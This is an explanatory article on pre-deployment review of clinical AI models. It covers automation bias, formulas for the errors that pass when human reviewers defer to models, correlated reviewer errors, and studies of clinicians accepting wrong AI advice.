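# Pre-deployment review of AI models when human reviewers defer to automated recommendations

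## What a pre-deployment review is and where people can defer

In a pre-deployment review, people examine a finished AI model and the evidence about it before an organisation puts it to use, then decide whether others may start relying on it. The review is a gate if it can stop or delay the release; otherwise it is only advice. The people who examine the model and help to decide are called gate reviewers.

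At Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, for example, an expert group reviews, approves and manages predictive models meant for patient care, according to the announcement *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The web page of Duke Health's *AI Evaluation & Governance (E&G) Program* shows checkpoints from design or selection, through testing and demonstration, to deployment. Reviewers look at more than accuracy. One framework covered in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* includes privacy, legal issues, patient safety and the fit with clinical work. It also calls for third parties to conduct assurance reviews alongside the health system's own governance team.

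After release, there is another human check. A case reviewer, such as a radiologist, pilot or benefits caseworker, sees the model's recommendation on one case and makes or confirms the decision.

### One model from finished build to daily use

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department wants a model to help its nurses decide which patients must see a doctor soonest. The model reads each patient's age, main complaint, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and gives an urgency level from 1 (immediately) to 5 (can wait). It also raises an alert when the readings suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

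The developers freeze the finished model and hand it over with their own test results. The hospital's gate reviewers are an emergency physician, a senior triage nurse, a statistician and an engineer. First, the engineer confirms that the frozen version is the one that produced the test results, which is dull work and easy to skip. The statistician then asks the hospital's analysts to run the model on last year's records and compares the urgency levels it assigned with what happened to those patients.

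The next step is a silent run, in which the model runs on live patients' data but nobody treating them sees its output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive and ovarian health, lists what a silent run can test: whether the data arrive, whether they arrive on time, how many alerts the model raises, and whether it is calibrated. A calibrated model's predicted risks match how often patients fall ill, so about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk become ill. In the example, the engineer checks the data feed, the statistician checks the calibration, and the nurse judges whether the department could cope with that many alerts. The systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes Duke's process, which also has a silent phase after evaluation on past records.

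If the silent run goes well, the gate reviewers allow a pilot in which a few nurses see the output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* lists different questions for this stage, including whether clinicians understand the output, why they override it, what happens when the system fails, and whether the model changes decisions as intended. The physician and the senior nurse go through the pilot cases together. All four reviewers then decide whether to approve the model for general release, approve it with conditions, send it back or refuse it.

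A good result at one stage of a review can't replace evidence from the others. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review of deployment research, warns that people cite studies of very different design as though they supported the same claims about clinical use. A committee can make the same mistake with its own file, for example by treating a smooth silent run, which only tests the data and alerts, as evidence of how nurses will respond to those alerts.

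Once the hospital releases the model, the triage nurse on duty is the case reviewer. When a patient arrives and the screen shows level 4, the nurse confirms or changes it. The analysts watch the monthly figures. The gate reviewers come back when the developers ship a new version, because the approval covered the old one. New versions are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that 44.9% had gone through software updates.

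### Two places where people defer

Deference can harm patients. If the model assigns level 4 to a patient who needs level 2 and the nurse confirms it, the patient waits too long. Human review is meant to catch the model's errors, and it catches fewer of them when the reviewer defers to the model. How often case reviewers accept wrong recommendations varies widely between studies.

People can also defer at the gate itself. The test on last year's records may cover 60,000 visits, which is too many predictions for a committee to read, so its members read a dashboard or a summary that a language model wrote from the test logs. Some software also proposes the verdict. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, describes a system that turns performance figures into one of four results: approve, conditional approval, clinical review or reject. The system compares each version of a model with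 a fixed minimum and with a fixed reference performance. In a trial on sepsis prediction, it gave one version only conditional approval because of drift between sites. Such results are useful, but "approve" depends on measures and thresholds that somebody chose earlier, and a gate reviewer who simply accepts the result is no longer checking those choices.

Reviewers can defer to paperwork in the same way. *Audit-as-code*, a 2026 proposal for automating such reviews, compared its own gate with weaker ones, including one that passed any model whose required documents were present, without checking the numbers in them. That gate's false-pass rate was 0.41, which the paper interprets to mean that it passed about 40% of the cases that failed the safety test. The benchmark used the proposal's own definition of a safety failure, so the figure does not estimate how often real committees go wrong,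 but it does suggest that complete documentation is weak evidence that a model is safe.

It is reasonable to infer from research on individual decisions that gate reviewers defer to AI-written analyses much as nurses defer to AI recommendations, since in both cases the source is usually right and checking it takes effort. This inference is less certain than the findings on nurses. Organisations have also deferred to ordinary software that involved no AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that it was in error, and so accepted the unlikely idea that hundreds of branch managers were thieves.

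The two kinds of deference differ in scale. A nurse who accepts one wrong level affects one patient, while a committee that accepts one wrong test result affects every patient until somebody notices. Each kind can also make the other more likely. Gate reviewers may approve a mediocre triage model because they expect nurses to correct it. The nurse is then a credited human check, meaning a case reviewer whose expected corrections the gate reviewers count as a safeguard. But nurses may correct the model less than the gate reviewers expected, because they assume that a model the hospital approved needs little correcting.

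### Automation bias, complacency and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence justifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a nurse enters level 4 because the screen shows it, even though the patient is grey and sweating. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when nobody looks for sepsis because no sepsis alert appears.

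Omission errors are harder to audit because a missing alert, unlike a confirmed level 4, leaves no entry in the record that somebody can later compare with the outcome. Analysts find these cases only if they start from the patients who fell ill and work backwards.

The worry that people cannot reliably oversee automation is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and they monitor badly when the equipment has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge also wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task"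 when the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, since even an alert operator then has no clear grounds for overruling it.

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested this worry in experiments, many of them with simulated flying tasks. The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from this work, and Skitka defines both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) noted that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately, and proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

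Complacency is reduced monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A complacent triage nurse, busy with a queue and a ringing phone, never looks at the blood pressure reading. A nurse with automation bias in the narrow sense may see that the reading is dangerously low and still give more weight to the level on the screen. Several of Skitka's studies tried to separate these possibilities by making the automated and the other information equally easy to see, so that failing to find the contrary evidence could not explain why someone followed the wrong advice.

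Researchers still disagree about whether the distinction is valid. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that some researchers stress the different causes of the two, while others see them as overlapping forms of the same thing. The review uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity. For a gate reviewer, the distinction seems worth keeping because it suggests different fixes. More time or fewer competing tasks might help the nurse who never looked, but it is less clear that either would help the nurse who looked and discounted what was there.

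Reliance can also be justified. A nurse who agrees with a good model on 95% of patients may be agreeing with correct recommendations. Romeo and Conti call reliance appropriate when people rely on the system where it is accurate and not where it is inaccurate. That standard works for scoring an experiment, where the right answers are known, but a nurse on shift has only the available evidence. If the readings, the patient's appearance and the patient's own account all fit level 4, accepting level 4 is reasonable even if it later proves wrong. A gate still has to count such errors, because the patient is harmed whether or not the nurse's decision was reasonable, but telling nurses to be more sceptical would not have prevented this one.

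One of Skitka's experiments shows why "rely less" is poor general advice. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that usually prompted them correctly. On six events where the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students working without it. Yet over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave more correct responses, 88.67 against 83.68. The aid was worth having even though it created new errors, but whether that trade is acceptable depends on how serious the new errors are. In triage, a single missed sepsis case can outweigh many small gains.

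According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. A review gate therefore cannot rely on a single figure for it.

### Five kinds of failure a gate may look for

The question "Does the model work?" is too vague for a pre-deployment review. At least five different things can be wrong with a finished model, and a test for one can miss the others.

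1. Poor average accuracy. The model is wrong too often overall. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Working alone, the models chose the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to ambulance, in 56.3% of cases on average. Newer models have overtaken all three, but this is what the failure looks like, and a set of cases with known answers exposes it.

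2. Poor accuracy for a subgroup. The average looks fine while one group gets worse predictions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. An oximeter is not AI, but the triage model takes its reading as an input and would take the error with it. If the group is small, the overall accuracy hardly moves.

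3. Failure in a new setting. A model that worked where its developers tested it works less well elsewhere, or later. In a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationwide, false positives rose over time and the share of alarms that were correct fell, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin report. Here the new setting was the same health system some time on.

4. A wrongly chosen prediction target. The model predicts something accurately, but it is the wrong thing. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of an algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for health need and so systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. A test that scores predictions against actual spending would not reveal this, since spending is exactly what the algorithm predicts. Somebody has to ask whether the target was the right one.

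5. Bad joint decisions by person and model. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers judged a language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of those 115 recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. An entry in the notes does not show that a patient came to harm, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Still, the clinicians kept fewer than half of the harmful recommendations out of the record.

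A test of the model alone cannot detect bad joint decisions. Suppose the triage model gives the wrong level to 50 of 1,000 patients. In one hospital, the nurses correct 40 of those errors and leave the right levels alone, so 10 patients end up with a wrong level. In another, the nurses correct only 5 and change 30 right levels to wrong ones, so 75 patients end up with a wrong level, more than if the model had decided alone. The model-only test gives 95% accuracy in both hospitals. Neither that test nor the silent run, which hides the model's output from the nurses, measures how nurses respond to the output.

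The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Two models can each assign the wrong level to 50 patients and get the same score. If the first model's wrong levels are so absurd that any nurse would reject them, while the second's are plausible enough that nobody questions them, the second model is much more dangerous.

Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through the same ten medical scenarios, some with one of three language models and others with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the group without them. Users fell short of the models' performance partly because they didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening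 message left out information the model needed. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answer.

Many of these users saw a correct suggestion and did not use it, so this is at most partly automation bias. Joint decisions can fail through too much reliance or too little, and a review gate that checks only for too much would miss these failures.

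Cheaper substitutes for human testing were also poor predictors of how people did. Bean and colleagues compared the participants' results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics and found them largely uncorrelated. When they replaced the participants with users simulated by a language model, the simulated users got better results than the real ones, and their results only weakly tracked those of real people.

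The participants were members of the public using models that are now old, so the numbers do not apply to trained triage nurses using a current system. A nurse knows which symptoms to report and would recognise more of the right answers. But training alone does not make people assisted by AI perform as well as the AI does on its own. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both conditions.

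## How to calculate the errors that pass when reviewers defer

Whether case reviewers make a model safer or more dangerous depends largely on three rates, which gate reviewers can put into one short formula. The model's error rate, e, is the share of cases in which its recommendation is wrong. The wrong-advice acceptance rate, a, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the case reviewer goes along with. The wrongful override rate, o, is the share of right recommendations that the case reviewer changes to a wrong decision. Then:

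final error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × o

The term before the plus sign covers the model's errors that pass the reviewer, and the term after it covers new errors the reviewer adds. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) accounts for errors in the same way, using four cases. A person can follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice or override wrong advice. Only following wrong advice and overriding right advice lead to a wrong decision, so only those two appear in the formula.

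The formula holds only if a reviewer who rejects wrong advice then makes the right decision. This is always true when there are only two options, such as admitting a patient or not, but the triage model has five urgency levels, so a nurse who rejects a wrong level 4 could enter level 3 for a patient who needs level 2. The simplest correction is to add a third term, e × (1 − a) × w, where w is the share of rejected wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with another wrong answer.

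### A worked example

Suppose the triage model assigns triage levels to 10,000 patients and gets 5% wrong, making 500 errors. Nurses wrongly override 2% of the 9,500 correct levels, which adds 190 errors. The gate reviewers approve the model assuming that nurses will accept 20% of the wrong levels. In that case, 100 of the model's errors would pass and the total would be 290, compared with 500 for the model alone.

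If the nurses accept 75% of the wrong levels, 375 errors pass. Adding the 190 wrongful overrides brings the total to 565, which is worse than the model alone. A 75% rate is plausible. In a mammogram experiment covered in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

| | Assumed (a = 20%) | Actual (a = 75%) |
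|---|---|---|
| Model errors that pass | 100 | 375 |
| Wrongful overrides | 190 | 190 |
| All wrong decisions | 290 | 565 |
| Final error rate | 2.9% | 5.65% |
| Agreement rate | 94.1% | 96.9% |

Even 565 is too low if nurses sometimes replace a wrong level with another wrong one. If they do that in a fifth of their rejections, the total becomes 590.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. It is the easiest figure to collect, because software can log it without anyone knowing the right answers. In the example, the nurses leave 9,310 right levels unchanged in both columns. Adding the wrong levels they accept gives 9,410 matches in one column and 9,685 in the other.

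The agreement rate differs by less than three percentage points between a human check that removes 80% of the model's errors and one that removes 25%, because the model is right in 95% of cases. With the same wrongful override rate, agreement would range from 93.1% if the nurses caught every error to 98.1% if they caught none. A manager who sees 96.9% agreement can't tell whether the nurses defer too much or the model is good.

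Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the range of final accuracy that a given agreement rate allows. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. For the hospital, with a 95% accurate model and 96.9% agreement, the same calculation gives a final error rate between about 1.9% and 8.2%. The error rate is lowest if the nurses change only wrong levels and highest if they change only right ones.

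Somebody therefore has to score a sample of final decisions against the right answers to measure final accuracy. As long as rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision, the share of cases in which people followed right advice equals (model accuracy + agreement rate + final accuracy − 1) / 2. The shares of the other three kinds of case follow by subtraction. At the hospital, the nurses followed right advice in 93.1% of all cases and wrong advice in 3.75%, which is 75% of the 5% in which the model was wrong.

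Schoeffer and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the model was right in about 67% of cases. In one version of the experiment, participants followed 85.9% of its recommendations and were 61.5% accurate. Their figures imply that participants accepted about 87% of the wrong recommendations and overrode about 15% of the right ones, so most of the recommendations they overrode were correct.

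### When a case reviewer improves on the model

A case reviewer lowers the number of errors only if correct overrides outnumber wrongful ones. This follows from requiring the final error rate to be below e. Subtracting e × a from both sides leaves (1 − e) × o < e × (1 − a), or:

o < (1 − a) × e / (1 − e)

At a 5% error rate, the last fraction is 1/19. Nurses who accept 75% of wrong levels therefore do more good than harm only if they override less than about 1.3% of correct levels. The nurses in the example override 2%, which is too many. At that rate, they do more harm than good if they accept more than 62% of wrong levels.

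The condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. Suppose the hospital buys a better model that is wrong for only 1% of patients, and the nurses behave as the gate reviewers first assumed, with a at 20% and o at 2%. The nurses let 20 errors through and add 198, making 218 in total, while the model alone would make 100. Nurses might override a better model less often, so rates from the old model are a poor substitute for measuring them with the new one.

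A reviewer who cannot tell right advice from wrong does not, on average, improve on the model if the model is right more than half the time. Such a reviewer rejects the same share of right and wrong advice, so o equals 1 − a, and the condition then requires e to be greater than 1 − e. This is why telling reviewers to "override more" does little to help. If the nurses changed an extra 10% of all levels at random, they would change 50 wrong levels and 950 right ones. In a very small test, though, a reviewer like this can beat the model by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows seven of ten recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of beating a model that is right on seven of the ten.

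The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad, but some triage errors do more harm than others. In the "actual" column of the table, the nurses fix 125 errors and create 190. They still reduce harm overall if the average error they fix would have done more than about one and a half times as much harm as the average error they create. That could easily be true if they mostly fix errors that would have endangered patients with sepsis, and mostly err by sending mild cases to a doctor too soon. It is safest to run the formula separately for levels that are dangerously low and levels that are needlessly high.

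### Two standards of success

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose that human oversight may count as successful if the person and model together do better than the model alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. Checking the second standard also requires the error rate of case reviewers who work without the model.

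In the hospital, the nurses and the model together get 5.65% of levels wrong. If unaided nurses get 8% wrong, adding the model reduces errors, even though the nurses make its output slightly worse. If unaided nurses get 4% wrong, the combination is worse than either the nurses or the model alone.

The same people can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 physicians, some of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's accuracy in stages, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. When the system was 90% accurate, participants got about 81% right, which was worse than the system alone. In the other three stages, they did better than the system but worse than participants judging without it. In the last stage, they were right 58% of the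 time, but the system was always wrong, so doing better than it was very easy.

The standard a gate should apply depends on what it is approving. If staff already do the work and the model is new, the minimum is "no worse than the person alone", since otherwise the organisation should leave things as they are. If the approval relies on the nurse to correct the model's errors, the gate reviewers also need evidence for "better than the model alone", because the nurse may introduce enough new errors to cancel out those corrections.

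Neither standard is easy to meet. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites earlier research showing that human-AI teams often do worse than either party alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, tested an AI assistant for people checking default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. People using the assistant generally did better than both the assistant alone and unassisted people. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them.

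### Negative consultations

To identify errors caused by advice, researchers count negative consultations, in which a person changes a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice. This requires knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice. A final error rate does not show whether the advice caused any particular error.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate shown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert corrected an earlier wrong answer when shown a correct AI estimate. Some of these changes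 might have happened without the AI, because an expert's estimate of the same image can drift over two weeks.

Using that 7% as *a* in the formula would be a serious mistake, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and nobody could have accepted wrong advice. They also include cases in which the expert was wrong from the start.

The hospital example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose the nurses write down their own level before they see the model's. On the 500 patients for whom the model is wrong, the nurses are right at first in 400 cases and make the same mistake as the model in 100. After seeing the model's level, they abandon 275 of their 400 right answers and keep all 100 wrong ones. Those 275 negative consultations make up 2.75% of all cases, but 69% of the cases in which the nurses were right at first and the model was wrong. The wrong-advice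 acceptance rate is 75%, because 375 of the 500 errors pass.

Published studies differ in this way too. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) uses the strict denominator and reports the share of cases in which people kept a correct first decision despite wrong advice. For these nurses, that share would be 31%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz-like questions with AI help, wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases in which they were correct at first. Neither figure can be used directly in the formula.

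*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first decision and the advice already agree. Perhaps nobody deferred in the 100 cases of shared mistakes, yet those patients still got the wrong level. Negative consultations are therefore the better measure of how far the advice changed people's minds, while the wrong-advice acceptance rate measures the errors that got through.

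A gate reviewer who confuses the two will be too optimistic. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets and found that people who first answered correctly and then received wrong AI advice kept their answer 80% of the time. This does not support the gate's assumption that a = 20%. If the nurses gave up 20% of their 400 right answers, they would add 80 errors to the 100 they already shared with the model, and a would be 36%.

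### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

A hospital that worries that one nurse will defer may add a second. If each nurse independently misses a share m of the wrong recommendations, a share m² gets past both. When m is 0.75, about 281 of the 500 errors get past two nurses, compared with 375 for one.

Independence is a generous assumption. If the misses correlate, the share that both miss is:

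m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two nurses' misses. It is 0 when a miss by one nurse makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, and 1 when both always miss the same errors. At r = 0.6, about 338 errors get past both nurses, so the second nurse catches only about 37 of the 375 that the first missed.

Dividing the expression by m gives m + r(1 − m), the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed. At r = 0.6 that chance is 90%. Nuclear engineers have long used an equation of this form. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes a 1983 handbook that offers five fixed values for r, which are 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. The handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

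Errors are correlated partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern where deference was not possible. In 53% of cases where one person had rightly disagreed with the AI, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer still sided with the wrong answer.

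Showing both reviewers the same recommendation adds another shared cause of error. Two nurses who judge a patient without it may each make mistakes for their own reasons, perhaps because one is tired and the other misheard the patient, and these mistakes rarely coincide. If both see a convincing but wrong recommendation of level 4, both become more likely to choose level 4 for that patient.

Suppose half of the model's 500 errors are plausible and each nurse accepts 95% of them, while the other half are odd and each nurse accepts only 55%. Each nurse still misses 75% of the errors overall, and the two never speak. But about 301 errors now get past both nurses, compared with 281 if their misses were independent, and r rises from 0 to about 0.2. r increases further as the nurses' decisions depend more on how convincing the recommendation looks and less on the patient. If the second nurse also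 sees that the first has approved the level, that adds another shared influence on their decisions.

Using a second AI system as the extra reviewer does not avoid the problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested how well AI systems found errors planted in astrophysics papers and reported an average correlation of 0.39 between ten systems' detections. Agreement between systems can also make people defer more. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the share of people misled rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

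Correlation between errors raises the joint error rate by the largest proportion when reviewers make few errors. In a worked example by Amoei and colleagues, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, more than twice as many, though r is only about 0.1. A gate reviewer who multiplies two small miss rates can therefore badly underestimate how often both miss, even if the correlation is slight.

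A second nurse can also add errors. If either nurse's override stands, and each independently overrides 2% of right levels, they replace about 376 right levels with wrong ones. With the 281 errors that pass both nurses, the total is 657 wrong decisions, more than the 565 with one nurse. So the hospital needs a way to settle disagreements. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending the case to an independent second clinician when the first clinician and the model disagree.

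Gate reviewers can estimate r with seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations that testers insert on purpose. Suppose two nurses each miss 30 of 40 seeded errors, and the second misses 27 of the 30 that the first missed. The second nurse's miss rate on those 30 is 90%, against 75% overall, so r is (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.6. Yang and Park used the same approach on student operators in a nuclear plant simulator and got values from about 0.2 to 1 for different pairs of tasks. Each estimate rested on only one or two joint failures, too few to establish r for any pair.

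## How often clinicians accept wrong recommendations

In everyday use, nobody may ever learn that a recommendation was wrong, so researchers who study how clinicians respond to wrong advice usually supply it deliberately. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for grading findings on breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

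| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The 45.5% figure is a rough estimate because that group had only five people.

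Only some of these accuracy figures convert exactly into the rates needed for a gate. A radiologist who gives a wrong category when the suggestion is right must have overridden it, so the wrongful override rate was between 18% and 20%. When the suggestion is wrong, a wrong answer could be the suggested category or a different wrong one, so the inexperienced radiologists' 80.2% error rate on those mammograms is an upper limit on their wrong-advice acceptance rate. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 38% of the 40 test mammograms wrong and the very experienced radiologists about 29%, while someone who copied every suggestion would get 30% wrong.

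The experiment had no condition without suggestions, so nobody can say how many of the same errors the radiologists would have made unaided. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it fell in the correct group: benign, intermediate or malignant. Choosing category 2 instead of category 1 would therefore not count as an error.

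Two smaller imaging studies did include unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review cited in the previous section, describes one in which ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. These are omission errors, which would be easy to overlook in a study that planted only false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at the images less when the AI had failed to flag a cancer.

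The other study used the AI's own false alarms rather than planted errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated a scan as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a harmless spot. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

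### Written cases with advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

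The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for the other group. These figures cover all six cases, and both groups had good advice in three of them. If the whole loss of accuracy came from the three flawed cases, the preferred diagnosis was right about 29 percentage points less often in those cases, or 37 points by the researchers' adjusted figure. Some of that loss may come from not having good advice, since the comparison group had the model's help and no group worked without it.

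Every doctor in this trial had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured acceptance directly in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. In the study, 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then found out whether it had been right and won or lost 10 points.

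The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers, the clinicians accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of correct ones.

These are close to the two rates in the formula, although participants only had to click "reject", without giving a better answer. If every rejection of a wrong recommendation had led to the right decision, the participants' error rate would have been 34%, well below the AI's 52%. But reviewers with these rates reduce errors only if the model is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. If the model were wrong in 5% of cases, they would raise the error rate to about 18%.

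Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation before learning whether it was right. On a seven-point scale, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A gate reviewer who asks staff how much they trust a model would therefore learn little about how they respond to its errors.

The sample has weaknesses. An online panel company supplied the participants, and nobody independently checked their credentials. Most were nurses, but they had to judge diagnoses, which physicians normally make.

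### Clinicians who resisted wrong advice

Doctors in a more realistic setting did much better. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with doses that were far too high or too low.

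The doctors then said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, which implies that they would have accepted 17%. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have refused the dose.

They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Not all of these stops are necessarily wrongful overrides, because doctors vary widely in the doses they choose for the same patient, and a doctor who stops one safe dose may well give another.

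A nurse following a script also urged each doctor, up to three times, to change their decision on one of the unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

Festor and colleagues point out that their extreme doses may have made the doctors look better at catching errors than they would be if the errors were subtler. The eye-tracking data, available for 19 of the doctors, fit this explanation. The doctors looked longer at the AI's screen when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised bad doses on sight, which wouldn't help with a dose that looks normal but is wrong for the patient.

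Dermatologists also rejected most wrong advice that contradicted their initial answer, but they rejected correct advice even more often. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin-lesion images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When a dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

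The AI's advice therefore led dermatologists to abandon 82 right answers and correct 139 wrong ones. The net gain of 57 in 5,352 decisions matches the improvement of about one percentage point in overall accuracy. The dermatologists kept more than 1,200 wrong answers even though they had been shown the right ones. On these results, the main problem for a hospital buying such a system would be paying for advice that clinicians rarely followed.

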